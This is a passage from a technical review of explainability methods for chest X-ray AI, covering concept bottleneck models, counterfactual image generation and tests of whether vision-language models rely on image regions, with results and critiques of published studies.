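Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, used phrase lists to find concepts in the MIMIC-CXR reports. A consultant radiologist needed about 20 minutes to list the concepts for six labels, and a program then searched the reports for matching phrases, skipping negated ones. This method takes little expert time and is easy to inspect, but it counts a concept as absent if the reporting radiologist saw it and didn't mention it.

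Image-text models learn their concepts from even less direct sources. HKUST SmartX (2026), a research group in Hong Kong, describes a pipeline that finds medical terms in the captions of scientific figures, links each term to a standard vocabulary, and uses a language model to check that the term is central to the caption, all without using the images.

Radiologists who check labels of this kind often do not fully agree with them. In the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed the findings that language models had suggested for 1,000 radiographs. In 61.9% of cases, most of their votes were "disagree" or "agree mostly". Counting the two together overstates the problem, but a concept model needs every item on the list to be right.

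Labels from older, rule-based software have the same problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels overall, and with fewer than 40% of the pneumothorax labels in CheXpert.

As with the Cambridge images, readers agree with one another far more about some concepts than others. In *CheXthought*, agreement on the same scale was 0.70 for fractures, 0.60 for lung lesions and 0.30 for pneumonia. A radiologist who corrects a pneumonia concept may therefore be replacing one defensible opinion with another.

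### Accuracy, and whether the list is the reason

One might expect a bottleneck to cost accuracy, since the second stage can't see the image. Recent chest X-ray models report the opposite. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, compared an ordinary classifier with three concept models that shared the same first stage, using 40,083 radiographs, 11 concepts and six labels:

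| Model | How it gets from concepts to labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | Links that a radiologist allowed | 0.797 |
| Causal (Learned) | Any links that fit the data | 0.763 |
| XpertXAI | Decision tree | 0.736 |
| InceptionV3 | No concepts | 0.683 |

The first stage had an average AUROC of 0.801 for the concepts themselves, from 0.725 for consolidation to 0.907 for "unremarkable".

The comparison probably makes the concept models look better than they are. The same kind of phrase search produced both the concepts and the labels from the same reports, so a model that predicts the phrases well is close to predicting the labels. An AUROC of 0.683 is also low for an ordinary chest X-ray classifier, although the labels here differ from the usual ones. The results suggest that a bottleneck needn't reduce accuracy when the concepts overlap this much with the labels.

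XpertCausal reverses the usual direction, from concept to disease, and models how diseases produce concepts. Its formula is a noisy-OR, in which each disease $j$ that is present has its own chance $\eta_{jk}$ of producing concept $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the concept appears without any of them:

$$P(c_k=1)=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j\ \text{present}}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

If pneumothorax produces "absent lung markings" with probability 0.7 and the background probability is 0.05, the concept appears in 71.5% of patients whose only disease is pneumothorax (1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715). Bayes' rule then gives the most likely diseases from the predicted concepts.

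A radiologist decided which links could exist. Without that constraint, the model learned that pneumothorax produces the concept "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46, which makes no clinical sense. Anyone can spot this error by reading the table of links, which is an advantage over a deep network. But a sensible table doesn't guarantee that the first stage detects each concept from the correct sign on the X-ray.

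The displayed explanation may not match the second stage either. XpertXAI, the model in the 2025 paper, predicts with a decision tree but displays the two highest-scoring concepts as its explanation. A patient with a large heart and a lung mass could get "enlarged heart" as a reason for suspected cancer even if the tree never used it. XpertCausal comes much closer to explaining the prediction because it ranks concepts by how much they contributed to it.

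In the 2025 study, a radiologist scored explanations for 40 radiographs with cancer and 20 healthy ones from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 on all the healthy films and most of the cancers, while heatmaps from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0. This is good evidence that the radiologist found the concept lists plausible, though it comes from one reader, and on a healthy film the single word "unremarkable" may be enough to score 3. The scores don't measure faithfulness to the model's reasoning, because the radiologist was judging relevance to the film. Radiologists have not yet formally evaluated XpertCausal.

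Concept models are getting larger. In *CLEAR*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-text model on 873,342 pairs of radiographs and reports as a basis for concept bottlenecks.

### What radiologists made of RadPRISM

*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), from Munich, includes the broadest reader study so far. The team trained a network on 323,562 radiographs and their German reports. Two radiologists defined 19 concepts, from "pacemaker" to "pulmonary edema", and a language model running inside the hospital split each report into one piece of text per concept. The network learned a separate image vector for each concept and matched it to the corresponding text. To classify a new radiograph, it compares each vector with phrases that mean "present" and "absent". It can also retrieve the most similar descriptions from old reports, which may mention details such as side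 or size.

Three radiology residents first reviewed the language model's labels for 200 reports, and their corrected labels matched the originals with a median F1 of 0.89 across the concepts. Editing existing labels tends to raise agreement. The residents also checked only how accurately the model labeled the reports, not whether the reports matched the images. For some concepts, the team also added invented sentences such as "No pacemaker in place" when a report had probably left out a normal observation.

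Splitting the reports by concept, instead of matching each image to its whole report, raised the average AUROC from 0.717 to 0.868. With a simple trained classifier on top, RadPRISM reached 0.890, compared with 0.859 for a classifier trained directly on the same image encoder. The direct classifier used only the encoder's summary of the image, while RadPRISM could use every patch. On Stanford images, RadPRISM averaged 0.861 without further training.

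Six residents, supervised by two experienced radiologists, then reviewed 200 radiographs, half from Munich and half from Stanford. They judged the classification correct in 83% of cases, the attention map in 85%, and at least one of the top three retrieved descriptions in 78%. Classification was least accurate for fractures, at 55%. Only one resident reviewed each case, with the model's answer visible. Most radiographs also lack most of the 19 concepts, so many of the correct classifications probably marked a concept as absent.

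A concept named after a finding may not be based on the finding itself, as RadPRISM's pneumothorax concept illustrates. On the Stanford images, RadPRISM classified pneumothorax almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.973, but the peak of its attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 10% of cases (there were few cases, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 30%). Drexel and colleagues think that the image resolution was too low to show the thin pleural line and that the model probably relied on context, such as a chest drain. RadPRISM has a separate concept for chest drains, but its training doesn't prevent the pneumothorax vector from using them too.

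RadPRISM's concepts are also its final outputs rather than steps towards a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether concepts explain a diagnosis or what happens when a radiologist corrects them.

A conflict between the classification and the retrieved description may be a warning sign that an individual prediction is wrong. The residents were significantly more likely to judge the classification correct when the two agreed, for example that there was an effusion, than when they conflicted. But both come from the same image vector, so they can share a mistake. For example, a pneumothorax vector that responds to chest drains could produce a confident "present" and a matching description.

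## What do counterfactual images show about a prediction?

A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's radiograph, altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. The reader compares it with the original. If the heart is smaller in the copy and the cardiomegaly score has dropped, heart size may be what produced the score. Unlike a list of concepts, this comparison is not limited to features that someone thought to name.

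For a radiograph $x$ that the classifier $f$ has flagged at threshold $t$, the aim is to find the nearest image that it would not flag:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<t$$

An image change too small to see can alter a classifier's prediction without helping to explain it. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels of a 256-by-256 radiograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an average absolute weight of 0.0125. If each of the 65,536 pixels changes by 0.004, about one grey level in 255, in the direction that lowers the logit, the logit falls by 65,536 × 0.004 × 0.0125 = 3.28. That would lower a score of 0.88 to 0.22, although the two images look identical. The altered image is an adversarial example, and a method for making counterfactual images needs a way to avoid producing one.

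### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, edited a compressed version of the radiograph instead of its pixels. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder $E$ reduces the image to a code $z$ of 4,608 numbers and a decoder $D$ redraws the image from that code. The software computes how the classifier's score would change with each number in the code, moves the code in that direction and redraws the chest:

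$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ strengthens whatever raises the score, and a negative one removes it. The software picks a range of $\lambda$ over which the score falls by 30% and rises by 5%, then joins the images into a short video. Because the decoder was trained to produce chest X-rays, it tends to turn a change in the code into a wider heart or a whiter lung rather than scattered noise. The method works without retraining the classifier, and Cohen and colleagues used it on three existing DenseNets.

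The counterfactual images depend heavily on the length of the code. With a long code, the changes were spotty and didn't clearly alter the disease. A shorter code made the heart seem to grow and shrink, but if the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. Yet longer codes gave difference maps that overlapped better with radiologists' boxes, so choosing the code length by IoU would have favoured the worse explanation.

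A heatmap can't show a change in size. It may highlight the heart, but cardiomegaly depends on how wide the heart is. *GANterfactual* points out that heatmaps have the same problem with texture. Edema and effusion can both whiten the base of a lung, and a heatmap highlighting that area looks the same for either. A counterfactual image could show a haze clearing for edema and the curved upper edge of the fluid vanishing for effusion.

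### A generator trained for one classifier

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, trained a generator to explain a particular classifier. It takes a radiograph and a desired score $c$, and draws a version of the radiograph that should get that score. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a series of images that runs from a negative prediction to a positive one. Training balances three losses:

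$$\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_f+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated radiographs from real ones. The second penalises any gap between $c$ and the score the classifier gives the new image. The third requires the generator to return the original radiograph when $c$ equals the original score, and also when it edits an image and then reverses the edit. This third loss gives extra weight to small structures and to devices such as pacemakers, which generators tend to leave out.

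The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR. Singla and colleagues compared their generator with xGEM, which searches an autoencoder's code, and with CycleGAN, the type of generator used in the COVID-19 shortcut study, which learns to translate between two sets of images without using the classifier. The table gives the share of edits that reversed the prediction:

| Generator | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Edema |
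|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| xGEM | 91% | 97% | 66% |
| CycleGAN | 43% | 49% | 57% |

CycleGAN's images looked the most realistic, partly because some were almost identical to the originals. Even a realistic edit doesn't explain a prediction if it leaves the prediction unchanged.

Even a successful edit shows only one way to change the prediction. *DISSECT* (2021) makes this criticism of progressive exaggeration, the earlier method that Singla and colleagues built on. For example, the pneumothorax score may rise as a pleural line appears in the video, but adding a chest drain might have raised it just as much.

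### Measuring the edited hearts

Radiologists have a measurement for cardiomegaly, the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. For effusion, the relevant place is the costophrenic recess, the corner of the chest that fluid blunts. Singla and colleagues trained a detector to score how healthy this corner looks, and took both measurements before and after editing. The averages were:

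| Measurement | Real, negative | Edited to positive | Real, positive | Edited to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Healthy-recess score | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Every change went in the expected direction and was highly significant. But the images edited towards disease still fell well short of real disease. Those edited to score above 0.8 for cardiomegaly had an average cardiothoracic ratio of 0.50, which is the clinical cutoff.

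Between each patient's original image and its edited version, the ratio rose by only 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the ratio fell in about a third of patients, although the edit was supposed to make the heart look enlarged. Some of this is measurement error. *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* compared a different automatic tool with thoracic radiologists, and 95% of the differences lay between −0.05 and 0.06. Still, 0.03 is a small change for an edit that moved the classifier's score from below 0.2 to above 0.8. Either this classifier is very sensitive to heart width or the generator also changed something else that affected the score.

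Some evidence supports the second possibility. When radiology residents watched the videos, 17 of their comments mentioned changes in density, contrast settings or other things unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. They had also used the network that measured the hearts to help train the generator, so the measurement wasn't fully independent.

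### What readers made of the images

Twelve residents took part in that study. Each saw six radiographs with the classifier's decision on cardiomegaly, first alone and then with each of three explanations. They rated how far they agreed that they understood the decision, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.31 with a heatmap, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the new videos. Only the difference between the videos and no explanation was significant. The videos were also the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses. (The paper's table implies 24%, but 57% fits better with the shares for the other options.)

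The free-text comments fit the argument about size. Several residents complained that the heatmap highlighted parts of the heart but not its border, or that they couldn't judge the width of the chest from it. However, the study measured whether residents felt they understood the classifier, not whether they were right about it. In 23 responses given without an explanation, residents said they understood the decision because it was correct or because they assumed that the system measured the cardiothoracic ratio. The analysis also treated the 72 responses to each question as independent, although they came from 12 people.

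Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to review 240 positive predictions covering six findings. Half of the predictions were false alarms. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a latent-shift video and map, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Compared with the heatmaps, latent shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01) and in false alarms by a nonsignificant 0.04 points.

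The explanation didn't lower confidence in the false alarms, as one that exposed errors would have. Cohen and colleagues say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They also note that some of the "false alarms" may have been labeling errors.

The radiologists found latent shift more intuitive, except for pneumothorax. One of them was sure that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube, which a developer could test.

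### The classifier's reasons or the generator's habits?

An edit depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and for latent shift the formula shows how. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ be the table of how each pixel changes with each number in the code. For a small shift,

$$x'_\lambda\approx D(z)+\lambda\,JJ^{\top}g$$

The classifier contributes only $g$. The decoder contributes $J$, which determines what the edit can look like.

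Suppose an autoencoder has a single number in its code. Enlarged hearts and pacemakers often occur together in its training data, so raising that number by 1 widens the heart by 1 unit and brightens the pacemaker by 0.5. If the classifier uses only the pacemaker, then $g=(0,1)$ and $JJ^{\top}g=(0.5,\,0.25)$, so the heart changes twice as much as the pacemaker. The score rises as the heart grows, and a radiologist watching the video would naturally conclude that the classifier was responding to the heart's size.

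Singla and colleagues' generator can make the same mistake in a different way. Its discriminator compares each edited image with real radiographs that have the requested score. If most of those radiographs show wide hearts, the generator is rewarded for drawing a wide heart, whether or not the classifier uses heart width. The cardiothoracic ratios therefore show that the edits resemble real disease, but they can't show that the classifier relies on heart width.

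*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* argues that an explanation should reflect what real images look like, because unrealistic changes are of little use to a physician. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator to produce these images explains one black box with another, so their method doesn't use one. For a scan with a negative prediction, their software finds the most similar scan with a positive prediction and identifies a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that positive prediction. It then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards those pixel values until the prediction changes.

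On brain MRI and photographs of skin lesions, the edits stayed closer to the originals than those made by generative methods, but they may look nothing like disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an auditor wants to find meaningless changes that reverse a prediction. A doctor who saw such an edit would learn that the classifier is fragile, but probably not why it gave this result for her patient.

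### Diffusion models

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) uses one as a filter. Its method runs an adversarial attack but passes the image through the diffusion model before it reaches the classifier, so changes that the filter removes can't affect the score. It then uses inpainting to confine the edit to the areas that changed most. *DocVCE* (2025) describes two other methods that screen the classifier's gradients to remove the adversarial part, one of them using a second, more robust classifier. These techniques were developed on images other than chest X-rays, and a realistic result can still reflect the diffusion model's own associations.

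Another approach uses one network as both generator and classifier. The model in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) reconstructs the image under each possible diagnosis and predicts the diagnosis that gives the smallest error. It can then redraw the image under a different diagnosis, and in one example the signs of effusion recede in both lungs. This approach can't explain a separate classifier, such as a DenseNet that a hospital already uses.

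*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, September 2026) describes RadCF, which edits radiographs without using the classifier. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The user specifies attributes such as the patient's age and sex, the direction of the beam and whether there is an effusion. The model converts the radiograph to noise using its true attributes, then generates a new image from that noise with one attribute changed. A developer can then give both images to any classifier and compare the scores. Because the classifier doesn't guide the edit, the edit isn't tailored to fool it. Xing and colleagues report that such pairs can reveal a classifier's shortcuts and help to reduce them.

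### Checking an edit

There is no true counterfactual radiograph of a real patient to compare an edited image with, so *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), which edits CheXpert images, uses a proxy measure. Several partial checks are possible.

One simple check on a counterfactual image is to have the autoencoder reconstruct the radiograph without editing it, then see whether the classifier's score changes. When Cohen and colleagues did this, the score fell by an average of 0.12 for images that had the finding. For one classifier, the average effusion score dropped from 0.54 to 0.32. The unedited reconstruction is therefore the right baseline, because a reader who compared an edited image with the original would attribute the autoencoder's drop to the edit. As another check, Xing and colleagues reverse each edit and measure how closely the result matches the original.

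The edited image should also show the same patient. In the study by Singla and colleagues, a detector found the pacemaker in only 52% of edited images, and other hardware in 63%. Without the special loss, these figures were 40% and 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some devices that were still there. When a pacemaker does disappear, a reader may wrongly conclude that removing it changed the prediction.

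A counterfactual edit should leave unrelated features unchanged, and separate classifiers can check whether it does. When RadCF was used to change only the beam direction, these classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. For the three older types of generator, the effusion figure was similar, at 70.6% to 76.2%. Some of the mismatches will be errors by the checking classifiers. Even so, if a diagnostic classifier's effusion score changes after such an edit, the cause could be the beam direction or an effusion that the generator accidentally added or removed.

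Small findings are particularly difficult for counterfactual methods. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) extends latent shift, and its method worked better for cardiomegaly but tended to fail for smaller abnormalities such as atelectasis.

Radiologists' ratings of how real the images look provide limited information. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 edited mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. Both kinds often got middling scores of 2 or 3. Realism ratings also don't show whether the classifier used what changed in the image.

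A developer can check for adversarial edits by running the edited image through a second classifier trained separately for the same finding. If the effusion score falls sharply on the first classifier but barely changes on the second, the edit may work only because of a quirk in the first. But the first classifier might instead rely on a real shortcut that the second didn't learn, so the developer still has to look at what changed in the image. Agreement between the classifiers isn't conclusive either, because two classifiers trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut.

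None of these checks would catch the misleading pacemaker video, which could look realistic and show the same patient throughout. To catch it, the developer has to apply the parts of the edit separately. If she widens the heart without altering the pacemaker, the score stays the same.

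## Do vision-language models use the image regions they highlight?

Changing one part of a radiograph and rerunning the model also works on vision-language models, but first we need to check that their answers depend on the image at all. These models also take a question, and a model asked whether a patient has an effusion could answer from the wording alone. A heatmap explains the answer only if the answer depends on the region it highlights. Overlap with radiologists' marks can't show that the answer depends on that region, or even on the image, since in the Hyderabad audit fixed templates matched the marks as well as the models' maps did on typical cases.

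### Swapping the patient

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with public weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five received both the image and the question. Two language models received only the question, as text-only controls. The eighth, the vision-only reference, received only the image and consists of simple classifiers, one per finding, on top of a fixed image encoder.

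Most of the questions (1,852) asked whether a finding was present. For these, the team kept the question and replaced the radiograph with another patient's. In a same-label swap, the new patient has the same label for that finding, and in an opposite-label swap the label is reversed. Only answers that were correct on the original radiograph count. Let $K$ be the percentage of them that stay the same after a same-label swap, and $F$ the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium combines the two:

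$$\text{premium}=F-(100-K)$$

The premium is positive only when a model's answers follow the label. A perfect reader would have $K=F=100$ and a premium of 100. A model that always answers Yes has $K=100$ and $F=0$, and a model that answers at random has $K=F=50$. Both have a premium of 0, even though half of the random model's answers change.

Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, kept 77.7% of its correct answers after a same-label swap, so it changed 22.3%. It changed 53.6% after an opposite-label swap, which is 31.3 percentage points more. The published value of this difference, the premium, is 30.9 points because it includes only the questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.

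| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Two text-only controls | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups. The top four in the table use the image. LLaVA-Med, which answered Yes to every question, ignores it, as the text-only controls must. They called Mistral "unstable" because its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about CheXpert radiographs. The team ran a compressed version of Mistral and a converted version of LLaVA-Med without comparing either with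 its reference implementation, so the original releases may behave differently.

Even the models that use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. The vision-only reference, which never receives the question, kept 40% of its own, so a kept answer doesn't show that a model relied on the question. A swapped radiograph is a new case, which a model can get wrong even when it uses the image. The premium therefore measures skill as well as image use, and a model that relies entirely on the image but reads it badly could have a low positive premium.

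The swaps also don't show what in the image the answer depends on, because the replacement radiographs match only on the finding's label. Replacing a radiograph that shows a pneumothorax with one that doesn't will often remove a chest drain too, so a model could do well by detecting drains. The view, or direction of the X-ray beam, may also help. On questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the premiums of the four systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, which is lower but still clearly above zero.

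Image use varied a lot by finding. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, these four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. Three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, so their answers about that finding hardly depended on which patient's image they were shown.

### A high score without an image

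In one set of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so the correct answer was always Yes. One of the text-only controls, a version of MedGemma that received no image, got 91.8% of these right, 4.5 points more than Gemma did with the image. The control answered Yes to nearly every question about a finding. On 1,400 questions where the correct answer was sometimes Yes and sometimes No, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% for always answering No.

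Balanced accuracy prevents this by averaging the accuracy on cases with and without the finding, so a constant answer scores 50%. On the questions that can't be answered without the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4% and the control's was 53.0%. Using the image helped, but much less than one might expect from a model that can describe a radiograph fluently.

Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%, though the radiologists saw sharper images, at 512 pixels across instead of 224. The systems that use the image erred mainly through false alarms, answering Yes in 40% to 49% of the cases without the finding. On a separate set of 80 cases, all with the finding present, the same two radiologists and a third scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered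 Yes.

Removing the image is a simpler test than swapping it, but the results are harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image answered No whenever they gave an answer. Gemma often replied instead that there was no chest in the picture. The models' accuracy therefore depended only on how many of the correct answers were No. The test showed each model's default answer, but not how the model treats a real radiograph.

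### Hiding the region a radiologist marked

The same 452 questions come with boxes that radiologists drew around the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed, box hidden | Changed, control hidden | Difference |
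|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

(Gemma's difference counts only the questions it answered under both masks.)

Hiding the marked region affected all four systems more than hiding another region did, but most correct answers stayed correct. The vision-only reference was the least affected, even though it can answer only from the image. An answer that stays correct therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the radiograph. The model may have used evidence outside the marked region, such as a drain or disease in another part of the lung.

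Part of the problem is that many of the boxes miss the main location of the finding. Two radiologists rated 120 boxes and judged that only 58 and 47 respectively covered it. Hiding the box also often left the radiologists' own answers unchanged. Of the correct answers that the two readers gave on the 100 positive cases, 38.4% and 13.3% changed when the box was hidden. The three vision-language models fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7% on the same cases. When the comparison was restricted to boxes that one of the readers had rated as accurate, that reader's figure rose to 62.2%, while the models' range was 18.9% to 35.9%. The other reader's figure was only 24.4%, so there isn't a clear human standard for judging the models.

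Masking tests can be misleading for findings such as cardiomegaly. The radiologists rated every cardiomegaly box as accurate, yet hiding it changed only 3% of Qwen's correct answers and 1% of the vision-only reference's. These small changes don't establish that the systems ignored the heart, because the black rectangle is about as wide as the heart it covers and the systems may still be able to infer the heart's size from it.

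A doctor can't use the model's confidence to pick out the answers that depend on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden and 94% for those that didn't. The other systems showed the same pattern. Some of this gap is expected, because a less certain answer is easier to reverse.

### Comparing heatmaps with hidden patches

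Lotfinia and colleagues hid regions that radiologists had marked, but did not test heatmaps. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heatmaps in three ways. Two of the tests measure plausibility by how much the heatmap overlaps with radiologists' boxes and with their outlines. The third measures faithfulness by comparing the heatmap with an occlusion map of the same image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan made the occlusion map by dividing a PadChest radiograph into a 16-by-16 grid, greying out each patch in turn and recording how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then computed the rank correlation between this map and the heatmap.

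For attention maps, the correlation was slightly negative in the base MedGemma-4B (−0.098) and in Qwen3-VL-8B (−0.117). It was also negative in two versions of MedGemma that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently (−0.050 and −0.168). LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so there was hardly any effect for the attention to match.

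Other heatmap methods did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried six on the three MedGemma models, this time comparing them with the size of each patch's effect, whichever way it moved the answer:

- **Raw attention, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients** all had negative correlations, between −0.18 and −0.28.
- **Winsor-CAM**, a relative of Grad-CAM, was between −0.06 and 0.05.
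- **RISE** was about 0.01.

The negative sign probably shouldn't be given much weight, because the correlations for attention in the same three models were slightly positive on VinDr-CXR, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is safer to conclude that these maps are of very little use for identifying which patches affect the answer than that they tend to highlight the wrong ones.

The RISE result also raises the question of whether the occlusion map is reliable. RISE also hides parts of the image, so it should agree with the occlusion map better than any other method does. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masks, which leaves the RISE maps almost flat. But if hiding half the image at random has so little effect, the effect of hiding a single small patch may be mostly noise. Hiding one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears in several places, as in the earlier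 example of fluid on both sides.

For the base MedGemma, 14.8% of the occlusion map's total fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of the attention. The diseased area seems to have mattered more to the answer than the attention map indicated. If so, a doctor judging the model by its attention would have underrated it.

Whether a model relies on the region a radiologist marked can also depend on the dataset. CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, doesn't give access to the attention between its text and the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the region inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. Hiding the boxed region had a clearly larger effect on VinDr-CXR (a difference of 0.568) but not on PadChest (0.038, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

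### Did the classifiers really pass?

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, "pass the same protocol" that the vision-language models fail, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The claim matters because it would mean the fault lies with the heatmaps from vision-language models and not with the tests.

The regions highlighted by a vision-language model overlapped with radiologists' outlines at least as well as those highlighted by the DenseNet, the classifier that supposedly passed. With gradient-weighted attention, one version of MedGemma had a hit rate of 39.7% in the paper's table, although the text gives 44% to 51% for the method. The DenseNet's hit rate was 37.5%. Shuffling the outlines lowered the 39.7% by 17.1 points and the 37.5% by 12.5 points.

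The case therefore depends on tests that hide parts of the image, and the paper reports few of these for the classifiers. It reports the insertion test for the DenseNet, whose map did only slightly better than a random one. The patch occlusion results include neither classifier, although according to a caption both pass all three tests.

So the comparison doesn't show that heatmaps are more faithful for classifiers than for vision-language models. A DenseNet's Grad-CAM map might correlate just as poorly with the effects of hiding single patches. The evidence against the vision-language models' maps doesn't depend on the comparison, but we can't infer from it whether switching to a classifier would help.

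### Finding cases where the important region is known

A heatmap is easier to judge when researchers already know which part of the image mattered to the answer. MedGround-Bench, the benchmark mentioned earlier from *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, collects such cases separately for each model. It starts with findings that have radiologists' boxes and asks the model whether there is evidence of the finding. A question has to pass three filters:

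1. The model answers correctly.
2. An image generator called RadEdit repaints the area inside the boxes without the finding, and the model's answer changes.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, once without that finding and once without any abnormality, and the answer stays the same both times.

The researchers applied the filters to six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. When the models answered directly, only about 4% to 34% of their correct answers passed the two editing filters, depending on the model and dataset. MedGemma-4B had the highest share and Gemma3-4B the lowest, both on the ImaGenome dataset. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions there correctly, but only 3% passed every filter. Every question is about a finding that is present, so a model inclined to answer Yes will get most of them right, as the text-only control did.

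A case can also fail the filters even if the model used the marked area. RadEdit may leave traces of the finding, or there may be enough evidence elsewhere for the same answer. The benchmark is therefore more useful as a source of clear test cases than as a measure of how often a model relies on the right region. It also includes only correct answers, so it can't be used to study heatmaps when the model is wrong.

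### Attribution by anatomical region

The paper also proposes a method of its own, MedFocus, which scores whole anatomical regions. The software takes a normal radiograph with 11 labeled regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and maps the regions onto the new patient. It then blacks out a box around each region in turn, as well as four left-and-right pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. If the answer is a sequence of words or word pieces $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and $\tilde x_c$ is the radiograph with region $c$ blacked out, the score is

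$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid\tilde x_c,q,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before $y_t$. Suppose the answer is the single word "yes". If its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.18 when the left lung is hidden, the score for the left lung is ln 5, or 1.61. MedFocus reports the region with the highest score. If hiding a region never lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole image.

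The table shows the average IoU with the radiologists' boxes for MedFocus and five of the 11 earlier methods on the direct-answer cases:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
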